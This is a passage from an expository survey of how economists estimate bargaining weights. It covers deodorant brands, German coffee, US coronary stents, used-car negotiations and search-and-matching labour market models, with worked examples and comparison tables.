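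Delaprez (2026), in *Unveiling Bargaining Impacts of Mergers and Divestitures*, developed a way to calculate such bounds and applied it to deodorants in the United States, using shop prices without data on wholesale prices or costs. The manufacturer's weight is

β = (p − γ − c)/(A + p − γ − c),

where p is the shop price, γ is the retailer's margin and c is the total cost of making and selling the product. A is the margin the manufacturer would earn if the weights were equal. An estimate of consumer demand provides γ and A, so only c is missing.

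Suppose a deodorant sells for $3.50 and the retailer's margin is $1.00. The other $2.50 covers the costs and the manufacturer's margin. If the retailer stopped stocking this deodorant, half of its buyers would choose another product in the same shop with the same margin. The retailer therefore gains only 50 cents from each one it sells. If the manufacturer has no other products, equal weights would give it 50 cents as well, so A is $0.50. The range for the weight then depends on what the analyst will assume about costs:

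| Assumption added | Possible cost | Manufacturer's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and margins are not negative | $0 to $2.50 | 0 to 0.83 |
| A similar product has the same cost, and its price minus the retailer's margin is $2.00 | $0 to $2.00 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| The retailer's own brand costs $1.50, and this product costs at least as much | $1.50 to $2.00 | 0.50 to 0.67 |

The second row uses the fact that a manufacturer won't sell at a loss, so if two products cost the same, that cost must be low enough for both to earn a margin. For the third row, Delaprez assumes that no manufacturer takes a margin on the retailer's own brand, so that brand's price minus the retailer's margin equals its cost.

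Delaprez acknowledges that other companies often make these own-brand products, but retailers buy in bulk and can usually choose among many producers. The data contained no own-brand gels or sticks, so Delaprez estimated the lower limit on costs for gels and sticks from the other products. Assuming that branded and own-brand products cost the same would give a single weight, 0.67 in this example. That assumption is harder to defend, because Delaprez quotes a trade publication's claim that an own-brand product of similar quality may cost 40% or even 50% less.

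In the *Online Appendix to “Unveiling Bargaining Impacts of Mergers and Divestitures”*, Delaprez offers competition authorities a simpler method, which is to assume that costs are some fraction of p − γ. For the $3.50 deodorant, fractions of 40%, 60% and 80% give weights of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50. An authority that knows the industry may be able to rule out some of these.

In the appendix, Delaprez also tries the opposite approach, which lets costs vary more freely but restricts the weights. It requires variables that affect manufacturers' margins but are unrelated to unobserved costs. Delaprez had three, enough to estimate one weight for the merged company, one for the buyer of the brands it had to sell, and one for their rivals, each held constant across cities and months. The choice between the two methods depends on whether it is more plausible that similar products have similar costs or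 that groups of firms have stable weights.

Both methods depend on the estimate of demand. Delaprez describes the manufacturer's weight as the variation in shop prices that the rest of the model leaves unexplained, so errors elsewhere in the model also affect it. If three-quarters of the deodorant's buyers, rather than half, would stay with the retailer, the retailer would gain only 25 cents per sale. At a cost of $1.50, the manufacturer's weight would be 0.80 instead of 0.67.

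### Private information

In all of these models, the parties know each other's payoffs even if the analyst doesn't. They reach a deal whenever there is a surplus, whatever the weight. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's value and the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, they may fail to reach a deal even when there is a surplus, and the weight can affect whether they do.

Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, study this case. Their weights apply to a sum of the parties' expected payoffs, so they are welfare weights rather than exponents in a Nash product. In one example, rescaled here, the cost and the value can each be anything from 0 to 100, with all amounts equally likely. A seller with all the weight sets a take-it-or-leave-it price halfway between the cost and 100. A buyer with all the weight offers half of the value. With equal weights, the best the parties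 can do is to trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The lowest value at which they trade is therefore:

| Seller's cost | Seller has all the weight | Equal weights | Buyer has all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 85 | No trade |

If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 68, a deal would create a surplus of 28 whatever the weights, but the parties trade only under equal weights. They can reach the equal-weights result by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller would ask 51.67, the buyer would offer 53.67, and they would trade at 52.67.

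Which deals fail can therefore help reveal the weight. When sellers have all the weight, low-cost sellers often lose deals by asking too much. When buyers have it, those sellers usually trade, and high-cost sellers rarely do. The overall failure rate is much less useful because it changes little with the weight. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% trade under equal weights and 25% when either side has all the weight.

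An analyst who looks only at completed sales can get the weight wrong. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 and all the bargaining weight sets a price of 70, and the buyers who accept value the good at 85 on average. Under the ordinary formula, the seller's gain of 30 out of an average surplus of 45 implies a weight of two-thirds, although the true weight is one.

The simpler models are still safe to use if values are far enough above costs. Suppose the machine costs the seller between 30 and 50 and is worth between 90 and 110 to the buyer. Even a seller who could dictate the price would not risk asking more than 90, and a buyer who could dictate it would offer 50. They would trade every time, and the weight would affect only the price. Loertscher and Marx suggest that hospitals and insurers may be in this position, but consider private information more important in some retail and media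 markets, where talks do break down.

Larsen and Zhang (2022), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, propose a different measure for such markets. They place a party's average gain on a scale from 0, what it would get if the other side dictated the terms, to 1, what it would get if it dictated them itself. In the example with costs and values from 0 to 100, a seller gains 4.17 on average if the buyer dictates, 8.33 if the seller does, and 7.03 under equal weights. The seller's score under equal weights is therefore (7.03 − 4.17)/(8.33 − 4.17) = 0.69. The buyer's is also 0.69. The two scores can add up to more than one because more pairs trade under equal weights than when one side dictates, so there is more to share.

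Larsen and Zhang applied the measure to 131,443 used cars that banks, rental companies and other large sellers offered to dealers. The seller sets a secret minimum price before an auction, and if the highest bid falls short, the seller and the highest bidder can negotiate. The bids reveal what the cars are worth to dealers. Larsen and Zhang infer what a car is worth to its seller from the minimum price the seller chooses. For example, suppose raising the minimum slightly would increase the chance of keeping the car by one percentage point and reduce the seller's average receipts by $95. A seller who is indifferent about the change must value the car at $9,500.

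This calculation requires data on cars that didn't sell, since sales alone wouldn't show how the minimum price affects the seller's chance of keeping the car. Only 16% of the negotiations that continued after the seller responded to the auction price ended in a sale, so there were many unsold cars. The average score across all the cars was 0.64 for buyers and 0.62 for sellers.

The choice of minimum price made these estimates precise enough to compare the two sides. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) had earlier studied about 265,000 negotiations from the same industry, but inferred sellers' values from whether they accepted the auction price. A seller who rejects $9,000 must value the car at more than some amount, but the rejection doesn't reveal how much more. The resulting bounds showed how much surplus the parties lost, but Larsen and Zhang describe them as too wide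 to show how the parties divided the rest.

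## What weights have been found between firms, and do they last?

Suppliers' estimated weights range from below 0.1 to above 0.8, and they vary nearly as much within some industries. For coffee, coronary stents and deodorants, researchers estimated separate weights for many brands or pairs of firms, which makes it possible to look for patterns in the differences and check whether they persist.

### Three markets

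Draganska, Klapper and Villas-Boas (2008), in *A Larger Slice or a Larger Pie?*, studied seven brands of ground coffee at six German retail chains in 2000 and 2001. They had shop prices and sales but no wholesale prices, so they used consumer demand to calculate each retailer's margin, then looked for the costs and weights that best explained the rest of the price. The manufacturers' weight averaged about 0.55. Brand averages ranged from 0.41 for Melitta to 0.67 for Dallmayr, and individual brand-retailer pairs from 0.20 to 0.74. The standard errors were about 0.04 at most, so sampling error can't explain differences this large.

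Draganska and colleagues also tried fixing the weights. The model's squared errors added up to 1,684 with every weight set to one-half, compared with 1,155 when they estimated an effect for each brand and each retailer. A model in which manufacturers set wholesale prices first, which under some extra assumptions amounts to a supplier's weight of two-thirds, did little better at 1,626. The estimated version has about a dozen more parameters, but that is few for more than 4,000 observations. One-half fits badly even though it is close to the average weight in this market, because the brands differ so much.

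These weights depend on the assumption that the chains compete on shop prices. If they were colluding, the same data would imply different weights. Observing wholesale prices removes one of the unknowns. *Revealing Bargaining Power* (2016) uses wholesale coffee prices from two chains in Chile with 80% of the market to examine how manufacturers and supermarkets shared profits, without first assuming a bargaining model.

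Negotiated prices are also available for coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold an artery open after a doctor clears a blockage. *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan 2014) used the prices and quantities of stents that 96 US hospitals bought between January 2004 and June 2007. Bare metal stents cost the hospitals around $1,000 each, and newer, drug-coated stents cost about $2,500. Prices for the same stent varied widely across hospitals. One coated stent had an average price of $2,508, with a standard deviation across hospitals of $317.

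In Grennan's model, the price is the supplier's cost plus the supplier's bargaining weight times the stent's added value. Added value is the surplus the hospital and the supplier create by dealing with each other, given the other stents the hospital can buy, adjusted because a higher price reduces sales. For that coated stent, the estimated cost is $1,103 and the added value is about $4,300. A supplier with a weight of 0.35 would therefore charge about $2,600, and one with a weight of 0.25 about $2,180.

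*Price Discrimination and Bargaining* (Grennan 2013) had used the same data to study what would happen if hospitals paid more uniform prices. In a 2011 version of the paper, the supplier's weight averages 0.33, with a standard error of 0.04, and ranges from 0.08 to 0.71.

The average is sensitive to costs, which are hard to estimate precisely from the data. Grennan recalculated it and got 0.43 with costs of zero and 0.25 with costs equal to the lowest prices in the data.

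Delaprez calculated a range for the bargaining weight of each of 17 deodorant brands sold in grocery stores in Hartford, New York and Philadelphia from 2004 to 2006. The lower limits average about 0.55, and 14 of them are above one-half. Unilever's Axe has the highest weight, at 0.82 to 0.85, while Suave, also from Unilever, has a range of 0.39 to 0.58. Delaprez notes that Tunçel (2025) also used bounds on the weight to study the French government's negotiations with drug companies.

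| | Coffee, Germany | Stents, US | Deodorants, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Draganska and colleagues | Grennan | Delaprez |
| Years | 2000–01 | 2004–07 | 2004–06 |
| Negotiated prices in the data | No | Yes | No |
| Supplier's weight, average | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Supplier's weight, range | 0.20 to 0.74 across pairs | 0.08 to 0.71 across all observations | 0.39–0.58 (Suave) to 0.82–0.85 (Axe) |
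| Main uncertainty | How retailers compete | Costs (average of 0.25 to 0.43) | Costs (within the bounds) |
| Fixed weights tried for comparison | 1/2 and 2/3 | 1 | Weights from before a merger |

### Prices that imply negative costs

The standard alternative to a bargaining model, in which suppliers set prices and buyers take them or leave them, gives absurd results for stents. Doctors choose the stent with little regard for its price. *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* estimates that raising the price of a bare metal stent by 10% would reduce its sales by only about 3.2%. A supplier that could set the price would keep raising it, because each increase would bring in more revenue and require fewer stents.

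The price p that maximises such a supplier's profit satisfies (p − c)/p = 1/e, where c is the cost of one more stent and e is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. Rearranging gives

c = p(1 − 1/e).

With a price of $1,000 and e = 0.32, the cost is −$2,125. The supplier would choose to charge $1,000 only if each stent it made earned it another $2,125 from somewhere else.

Across the whole dataset, *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* finds that assuming hospitals don't bargain implies average costs of −$2,211 for bare metal stents and −$2,481 for coated ones. Industry experts put the true costs at $100 to $400 and $400 to $1,600. When the model allows hospitals to bargain, the estimated costs are $34 and $1,103, with standard errors of $79 and $286. These estimates are imprecise but believable. Bargaining by hospitals explains why prices are lower than suppliers would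 like, without implying negative costs.

The prices hospitals charge raise the same difficulty. Insured patients pay little of the bill themselves, so price hardly affects which hospital they choose. A model in which hospitals set prices for patients would again imply negative costs, because it leaves out the insurer, which negotiates the prices and pays most of the bill.

A weight of one-half would not solve the problem for stents. Combined with the average prices and estimates of demand, it implies a cost of roughly −$500 for a typical bare metal stent and about $400 for coated stents, which is at the bottom of the experts' range for coated stents.

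Giving every hospital the same weight causes a second problem, whatever the weight is. If two hospitals get the same added value from a stent but one pays $2,600 and the other $2,180, the model can explain the gap only if the supplier spends hundreds of dollars less on a stent for the second hospital than on an identical one for the first. *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* notes that any model with fixed bargaining weights will produce this kind of unreasonable variation in costs.

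### Size, brands and experience

These differences may arise because large firms bargain better. Draganska and colleagues find some support for this in the coffee market, where larger retailers and larger manufacturers both had larger weights, by similar amounts. The suppliers' average weight was 0.62 against Spar, the smallest chain, and 0.47 against Markant, the second largest, but it was 0.57 against Metro, the largest. With six retailers, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

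The stent data cover many more buyers. Grennan measured a hospital's size by the number of diagnostic procedures it performed, and found no meaningful relationship between size and bargaining weight. Region, teaching status and public ownership didn't matter either. Large buyers may still pay less in other markets because suppliers have more to lose if talks fail, but that advantage is part of the disagreement payoffs, not the bargaining weight.

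The weight also varies between brands owned by the same company. Tchibo and Eduscho coffee belonged to one manufacturer, yet its average weight was 0.66 for Tchibo and 0.44 for Eduscho. The gap between Axe and Suave is similar. A company's negotiating skill is unlikely to vary this much between its products.

Shoppers' loyalty to a brand should raise its estimated weight only if the demand estimates understate that loyalty. If Axe disappeared from a shop, its buyers might go elsewhere, but the model already includes that loss in the retailer's disagreement payoff. If the demand estimates understate the loss, the model will overestimate a popular brand's bargaining weight.

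The first finding that Draganska, Klapper and Villas-Boas (2010) list in *Bargaining Power in the Distribution Channel* is that the weight depends on who is bargaining with whom. The coffee brand Melitta, for example, had a weight of 0.20 against the retailer Markant but 0.49 against Metro. The finding looks less important in their own comparison of models, where most of what the weights can explain about coffee prices comes from knowing the brand and the retailer separately. A model that added a brand effect to a retailer effect had squared errors of 1,164, and giving each of the 42 pairs its own weight reduced them only to 1,059.

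In the stent market, the match between the two firms matters more. The identities of the hospital and the stent explain 29% of the variation in relative bargaining strength. The particular pairing explains another 36%, and the remaining 35% is change over time within pairs.

Grennan also estimated an average strength for each firm, on a scale that sets the strongest hospital at 100. The stents average 30, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The hospitals range from 40 to 100. A typical stent therefore has a weight of 30/(30 + 40), or 0.43, against the weakest hospital and 30/(30 + 100), or 0.23, against the strongest. Some hospitals consistently got better terms than others, whichever supplier they bargained with.

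This consistency matters because the weight in Grennan's model includes whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. He calculates that, after subtracting costs, differences in weights account for 79% of the price variation between hospitals, and differences in added value account for the rest. Grennan accepts that such a weight could be just "a measure of our ignorance". But if it were pure noise, the same hospitals would not keep doing well with different suppliers. These hospitals might still share some other feature that the model omits, such as belonging to a group that negotiates for all its members.

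Experience plausibly explains part of the change over time. Hospitals' strength relative to suppliers rose by about 19% between 2004 and 2007, enough to reduce a supplier's weight from 0.33 to 0.29. Relative strength rose most where hospitals had been doing worst, by 32% at the bottom tenth of the distribution compared with 11% at the top tenth. Grennan reads this as a sign that hospitals were learning. A general weakening of suppliers would not obviously have helped the weakest hospitals most.

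Hospitals may simply be learning what others pay. Grennan and Swanson, in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, found that greater price transparency mainly helped hospitals that had been paying high prices for brands they bought in large volumes. These hospitals saved an average of 3.9% on products that doctors choose, such as stents, and 1.6% on commodity supplies. Existing contracts limited the savings, since a hospital that discovers it is overpaying may have to wait to renegotiate.

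The role of individual negotiators is harder to assess, because none of the three datasets identifies them. Grennan cites Bennett (2013), who found that the prices car dealerships negotiated depended on how the dealership was organised. In hospitals, too, a large weight may reflect organisation more than negotiating skill. The model estimates a stent's value from doctors' choices, but administrators negotiate the price. If the administrators care more about money than the doctors do, and have enough authority to act on it, the hospital will appear a better bargainer.

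### Using a weight in a new situation

Researchers often estimate these models to predict the effects of a policy. In *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford and Yurukoglu (2011) studied a rule that would make distributors offer channels individually instead of only in packages. They predicted that the fees distributors pay for channels would rise by 103%, and that higher prices would then offset what consumers gained from being able to choose. In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford, Lee and colleagues used data on US cable and satellite television from 2000 to 2010 to study what happens when a distributor and a regional sports channel have the same owner. Both studies involve negotiations under conditions that differ from those in the data, so the analyst has to decide what the weights will be under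 the new conditions.

The stent estimates show why that choice matters. Suppose the hospital with a strength of 40 merges with the one with a strength of 100. The data from before the merger don't reveal which strength the new organisation will have. With the added value and cost of the coated stent above, and a supplier with a strength of 30, the possibilities are:

| Merged hospital bargains like | Supplier's weight | Price for both hospitals |
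|---|---|---|
| The weaker hospital | 0.43 | $2,950 |
| Their average | 0.30 | $2,390 |
| The stronger hospital | 0.23 | $2,100 |

The price also depends on how the merger affects competition. Grennan finds that more uniform prices tend to work against hospitals, because they soften competition between suppliers. If two hospitals prefer rival brands and negotiate separately, each supplier can offer a low price to the hospital where its brand is less popular. A single price makes that discount more expensive for the supplier, because the hospital that prefers its brand gets the discount too.

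Actual hospital mergers have produced small savings. Craig, Grennan and Swanson, in *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, examined supply purchases by US hospitals from 2009 to 2015. Hospitals that another organisation acquired saved 1.9% on average, while the acquirers had no significant savings. Prices had varied a good deal between hospitals before the mergers, so savings could have been larger if the weaker bargainer had adopted the stronger one's terms. These results concern prices rather than weights, but they give little reason to assume that a merged buyer will bargain as well as the stronger of the two hospitals did before the merger.

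Delaprez tested directly whether weights stay the same after a change of ownership. In October 2005, the US Federal Trade Commission allowed Procter & Gamble, which made Old Spice and Secret, to merge with Gillette on condition that they sell Gillette's Dry Idea, Right Guard and Soft & Dri deodorants to another company. Henkel, which had not previously sold deodorants in the United States, bought them in February 2006 through its subsidiary Dial.

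If the weights had stayed the same, the prices of all three brands should have fallen, because a supplier with fewer brands has more to lose when a retailer drops one. Soft & Dri became up to 8% cheaper relative to rivals outside the deal, and Right Guard's price showed no clear change. But Dry Idea became up to 7% more expensive, although a model with constant weights predicted a fall of 0.2% to 0.5%.

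Delaprez estimates that the suppliers' weights fell for the brands Procter & Gamble kept and rose for those Henkel bought. How much they changed depends on costs. At the lower limit for the weights, a brand Procter & Gamble kept would go from 0.53 to 0.47, and one Henkel bought from 0.55 to 0.58. At the upper limit, the kept brand would go from 0.66 to 0.63, and the bought brand from 0.70 to 0.72. When Delaprez let the change differ among the three brands Henkel bought, the weights rose for Dry Idea and Right Guard but hardly changed for Soft & Dri.

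A simple comparison could be misleading because the merging companies had a say in which brands to sell and to whom, and they might have sold brands that were about to get better terms anyway. Delaprez corrected for this with measures of how strictly the European Union was treating mergers at the time, combined with each company's distance from its headquarters. The reasoning is that European regulators influenced the decision to merge and sell brands worldwide, but had no effect on a manufacturer's talks with an American supermarket. Without this correction, the weight would have fallen only from 0.53 to about 0.51.

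One reason for caution is that all the evidence comes from a single deal, so the estimates could include the effects of anything else that happened to these brands in the same months. The test is also partly circular. Delaprez infers the weight from the shop price, and an unexpected price rise tends to produce a larger weight, so it isn't surprising that the model predicts the right direction for Dry Idea. With the estimated changes in both costs and weights, the model predicts a rise of 1.3% to 2.7%, well short of the largest rise in the data.

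Delaprez offers two explanations for the changes but cannot separate them. Procter & Gamble may have chosen a sale that would benefit it, since higher prices for Dry Idea and Right Guard would lead some shoppers to switch to its own brands. Delaprez calculates that the increase in the two brands' bargaining weights raised the merged company's profit by 1.2% to 1.7%. The other explanation is bargaining skill, which may be greater in smaller organisations, where local managers have more control. Business reports also said that several of Gillette's top managers left after the merger. If the skill belonged to them, a weight estimated under the old ownership would not describe the new company.

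A weight can go out of date even without a merger. The stent suppliers' weight fell by about four percentage points in three years because hospitals got better terms relative to the value of the stents. An analyst who used the 2004 weights for 2007 would have predicted prices that were too high.

### A missing alternative

An estimated weight can also fail to carry over because the analyst overlooked a threat of replacement and mistook its effect for a small weight. In the earlier example of two identical manufacturers, one of them kept half the profit under Nash-in-Nash but nothing once Ho and Lee's threat of replacement was added.

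Suppose the buyer of the machine could turn to a second seller, and all weights are one-half. The first seller has to match the lowest price the second would accept, unless that price is more than the 70 the first would get with no rival.

An analyst who doesn't know about the second seller will explain the lower price with a smaller weight:

| Lowest price the unused seller would accept | Price of the machine | Weight the analyst calculates |
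|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 70 or more | 70 | 0.50 |

The true weight is one-half in every row. The analyst's mistake leads to wrong predictions when something changes. Suppose the unused seller would accept 50, and the analyst has calculated a weight of 0.17. If that seller goes out of business, the analyst expects the price to stay the same, but it rises to 70. If instead the machine becomes worth 120 to the buyer, the analyst expects a price of 53.33, but it stays at 50 because the buyer can still threaten to switch to the unused seller.

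Some patterns in the estimated weights could reflect threats that the models leave out. In the German coffee market, retailers had larger weights if their store brands were priced closer to the national brands. Draganska and colleagues treat this as a source of bargaining power. The larger weights could also arise because a retailer with a good store brand can threaten to give it a national brand's shelf space, a threat their model omits.

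The stent suppliers' low average weight raises the same question. Grennan assumes that if talks with one supplier fail, the hospital buys other stents at prices it has already agreed. But the hospital might be able to make the remaining suppliers compete for the extra business. If that were worth $1,000 per coated stent, the surplus in the earlier example would shrink from $4,300 to $3,300, and a supplier's weight of 0.33 would become 0.43 at the same price.

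Bare metal stents give some support to this idea. Hospitals that gave one of these stents a larger share of their business got better terms on it. When the share was five percentage points larger, a typical difference between hospitals, the supplier's weight was about 0.28 instead of 0.33. Grennan found no such discount for coated stents. Bare metal stents are an older technology with many similar versions, so administrators can more easily persuade doctors to switch, and suppliers have more reason to fear losing business.

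## How large is the weight of workers facing employers?

Economists have used both 0.05 and 0.72 as the worker's weight in the same model of the US labour market. A recent estimate based on pay and productivity is 0.17 in US manufacturing and 0.21 in France.

A worker's disagreement payoff is harder to determine than a retailer's. Someone who turns down a job goes back to looking for another, so the payoff depends on how long the search takes and what other employers pay. Workers bargain over those wages too, so the payoff also depends on the bargaining weight itself.

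### The wage rule

*Unemployment and Vacancy Fluctuations in the Matching Model* (Hornstein, Krusell and Violante, 2005) sets out the standard job-search model. An employed worker produces p per period. An unemployed person gets b, the value of not working, which includes unemployment benefits and free time, net of the cost of searching. A firm pays c for each period it keeps a vacancy open. Market tightness, θ, is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker.

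Firms add vacancies until the expected profit from one more only just covers its cost. If vacancies fill at a rate q, a firm's gain from hiring must therefore equal c/q, the average cost of filling a vacancy. The worker's gain is β/(1 − β) times as large. Unemployed people find jobs at the rate θq, so the prospect of a job adds θq × (c/q) × β/(1 − β) to the value of each period out of work. The disagreement payoff per period is

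d = b + βcθ/(1 − β).

The wage is d + β(p − d), as in any split of a surplus, and substituting for d gives

w = β(p + cθ) + (1 − β)b.

Economists often describe cθ as the hiring costs that an agreement saves. It enters the rule through the worker's disagreement payoff, because a worker can find another job quickly when vacancies are plentiful.

Suppose a worker produces 100, the value of not working is 40, cθ is 21 and the worker's weight is 0.72. The disagreement payoff is then 94 and the wage is about 98. The wage is close to output because the disagreement payoff is high, and the weight divides only the remaining 6.

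### The efficient weight

In *On the Efficiency of Matching and Related Models of Search and Unemployment*, Hosios (1990) worked out which weight would give firms and workers the right incentives to enter the market. A firm that opens a vacancy ignores that some of the people it hires would otherwise have worked for other firms.

Suppose there are 100 vacancies, firms make 50 hires a month, and 1% more vacancies would raise hires by 0.28%. One extra vacancy has about a 50% chance of being filled but adds only 0.14 hires, because the other 0.36 are hires that other firms would have made. If each hire creates a surplus of 100, the vacancy adds 14 to the total surplus, while the firm that opens it expects to gain 50(1 − β), where β is the workers' weight. These amounts are equal when β is 0.72. At a weight of one-half, the firm would expect to gain 25, so it would open a vacancy that cost 20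 even though it added only 14 to the total. At a weight of 0.9, the firm would expect to gain 5, so it would pass up some vacancies that would add more than they cost.

In general, if m is the number of hires and v the number of vacancies, one more vacancy adds ∂m/∂v hires, and the firm's expected share is (1 − β)m/v. The firm's incentive is right when

1 − β = (v/m)(∂m/∂v),

which is the elasticity of hires with respect to vacancies, meaning the percentage rise in hires when vacancies rise by 1%. If doubling both vacancies and unemployment doubles hires, the elasticities for vacancies and unemployment add up to one. The efficient β is then the elasticity with respect to unemployment, usually written α. This is the Hosios condition. Hosios showed that almost the same condition gives people the right incentives to search hard and to turn down poor matches.

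The condition changes if tightness affects how much a match produces. Julien and Mangin (2016), in *Efficiency in Search and Matching Models*, show that the firms' efficient share is then the elasticity of the number of matches plus the elasticity of the average surplus. In the example, if 1% more vacancies also raised the average surplus by 0.1%, the firms' efficient share would rise from 0.28 to 0.38 and the workers' efficient weight would fall from 0.72 to 0.62.

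### Efficiency as a source of numbers

The Hosios condition offers a convenient way to choose β, because an economist can estimate α from hires, vacancies and unemployment without wage data. Shimer (2003), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies*, set β to one-half, calling this standard in a literature that "lacks any evidence to the contrary". α was also one-half, so the model satisfied the condition. For the published version, Shimer (2005) estimated that a 1% rise in tightness raises the rate at which people find jobs by 0.28%. This implies an α of 0.72, and Shimer set β to 0.72 as well, without using data on how workers and employers divide the surplus.

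Nothing in the model makes the weight tend towards α, the elasticity that describes how people and vacancies meet, because the weight describes how a worker and an employer split the gains once they have met. Hosios points out that wages in these models cannot guide anyone's search, because the parties set them only after meeting. Hornstein and colleagues see no clear reason to regard real job search as efficient.

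The condition has a better defence if employers advertise wages before workers apply. A firm that offers too little then attracts few applicants, and Shimer notes that competition of this kind maximises output. But this defence requires firms to stick to the wages they post, so it does not apply where firms and workers bargain after meeting.

An economist who uses the condition assumes that firms already open the efficient number of vacancies, and so can't use the model to find out whether they open too many.

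### Two explanations of unemployment swings

In the United States, the standard deviation of tightness is almost 20 times that of labour productivity. Shimer found that the standard model predicts nearly equal standard deviations. In the model, when productivity rises, firms open more vacancies and unemployed people find jobs sooner. This raises workers' disagreement payoffs, so wages absorb most of the extra output and firms have little reason to open still more vacancies.

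Hagedorn and Manovskii (2008), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies Revisited*, instead used the cost of creating vacancies and the movement of wages over the business cycle to set both the workers' weight and the value of not working. Their model matches the swings in unemployment. Hornstein and colleagues examine an earlier version of this calibration, which relied on a profit margin of about 3% and on evidence that wages rise by 0.5% when productivity rises by 1%. That version puts the weight at about 0.05 and the value of not working at 95% of output.

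The two sets of parameters, with output at 100, give these results:

| | Shimer | Hagedorn and Manovskii |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's weight | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Value of not working | 40 | 95 |
| Value of job prospects while unemployed | 54 | 2 |
| Disagreement payoff | 94 | 97 |
| Wage | 98 | 97 |
| Rise in wage if productivity rises by 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Rise in tightness | 1.7% | 24% |
| Fall in unemployment | 0.45% | 6.2% |

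The wages are almost the same, so we can't tell from the level of pay which weight is right. The response of wages to productivity is more informative, but a small difference in that response can greatly change the implied weight. With a profit margin of 3% and the other parameters unchanged, a wage response of 0.50% implies a weight of 0.05, while responses of 0.72% and 0.90% imply weights of 0.12 and 0.28. Hornstein and colleagues estimated a response of 0.57% or 0.72%, depending on how they removed the long-run trend.

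### The value of not working

It would be easy to conclude from the table that a low weight makes unemployment volatile. In fact, the value of not working accounts for most of the difference. The percentage rise in tightness when productivity rises by 1% is

[(r + s + βλ)/(α(r + s) + βλ)] × p/(p − b),

where r is the interest rate, s is the rate at which jobs end and λ is the rate at which unemployed people find work. Hornstein and colleagues use quarterly values of 0.012, 0.10 and 1.35. Changing one parameter at a time, and adjusting the vacancy cost so that people find jobs at the same rate, gives these responses:

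| Value of not working | Weight of 0.72 | Weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 95 | 21% | 24% |

Ljungqvist and Sargent (2015), in *The Fundamental Surplus in Matching Models*, explain why the weight has so little effect. The weight appears only in the formula's first factor, which cannot exceed 1/α, or 1.39 here. If the value of not working is 40, no weight can raise the response above 2.3%. The second factor has no such limit. A 1% rise in productivity adds 1 to the gap between output and the value of not working, which is 1.7% of a gap of 60 but 20% of a gap of 5.

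In the lower-left cell, where the weight is 0.72 and the value of not working is 95, a 1% rise in productivity raises wages by almost 1% and tightness by 21%. This also casts doubt on the idea that large swings require sluggish wages. Ljungqvist and Sargent make the general point that a weak wage response is neither necessary nor sufficient for large swings. A low weight is not necessary either, since Hornstein and colleagues calculate that tightness would rise by 82% with a fixed wage of about 98 and no bargaining.

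The model may not need to produce such a large response. Tightness and productivity have a correlation of only about 0.4 in the US data, so a 1% rise in productivity goes with an average rise in tightness of about 7%. Other causes may explain the rest of the variation in tightness. The model can match the 7% response with a weight of 0.72 if the value of not working is about 86, or with a weight of 0.05 if that value is about 83, so this evidence still barely narrows the range of possible weights.

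Hornstein and colleagues mainly object that Hagedorn and Manovskii's calibration makes unemployment too sensitive to benefits. Under that calibration, a 1% rise in the value of not working lowers the rate at which people find jobs by 6.3%. Studies of actual benefit changes, including reforms in Canada and Slovenia, found that a 1% change in benefits changes the time people spend unemployed by only 0.1% to 1%.

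That comparison overstates the problem if benefits are only part of the value of not working. If benefits replace 20% of the wage and free time accounts for most of the rest, a 1% rise in benefits raises the value of not working by only about 0.2%. The predicted effect on job-finding is then about 1.3%, which is still slightly too large.

### Estimates from pay and productivity

The wage rule suggests a direct way to estimate the weight. If two firms face the same labour market and a worker at one produces 10 more than a worker at the other, their wages should differ by 10β. Mengano (2025) used this idea in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power* to estimate weights for the United States and France.

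Firms do not report how much an extra worker would produce, so Mengano first estimated it from their output, capital and number of employees. He then compared wages with this measure across firms in the same narrow industry and year, assuming that their workers had equally good alternatives. Wages and productivity can affect each other, so he predicted each firm's current productivity from its productivity in the previous year and used the prediction to estimate the workers' bargaining weight.

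| | US manufacturing | France, all industries | French manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1960–2019 | 1994–2019 | 1994–2019 |
| Worker's weight | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Standard error | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The French data cover about 9 million firm-years. The US data cover about 14,000, all from listed companies that chose to report their wage costs, and those companies may not be typical.

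The weights behind these averages changed a lot over time. In US manufacturing, the weight was about 0.16 in the 1960s, peaked at 0.34 in the 1980s and fell below 0.15 in the 2010s. In French manufacturing, it fell from about 0.40 in the mid-1990s to 0.20 in 2019. French men had more than twice the bargaining weight of French women, though the gap narrowed as the men's weight fell. Mengano notes that many macroeconomic models assume an equal split, which would give workers too much weight in both countries in every period he studied.

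These weights are also well below Shimer's matching elasticity of 0.72. The Hosios condition implies that firms with so much of the surplus would open too many vacancies, and Mengano concludes that they do hire more workers than is efficient.

The standard errors are small, but they do not account for the main possible sources of bias. If productive firms hire people who could earn more elsewhere, part of the pay gap comes from differences in workers' disagreement payoffs, and the estimated weight is too high. If firms smooth wages over several years, last year's productivity directly affects this year's pay, and Mengano assumes it does not. He got similar results when he used only new changes in productivity, which makes smoothing less of a concern.

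Mengano also found that workers' estimated weights in French regions were closely correlated with how far a few employers dominated local hiring, and he takes this as support for the estimates. But the correlation could equally be a sign that the estimates are biased. A worker with few other employers to turn to has a lower disagreement payoff, and this may show up as a lower weight in a model that assumes equal alternatives across an industry.

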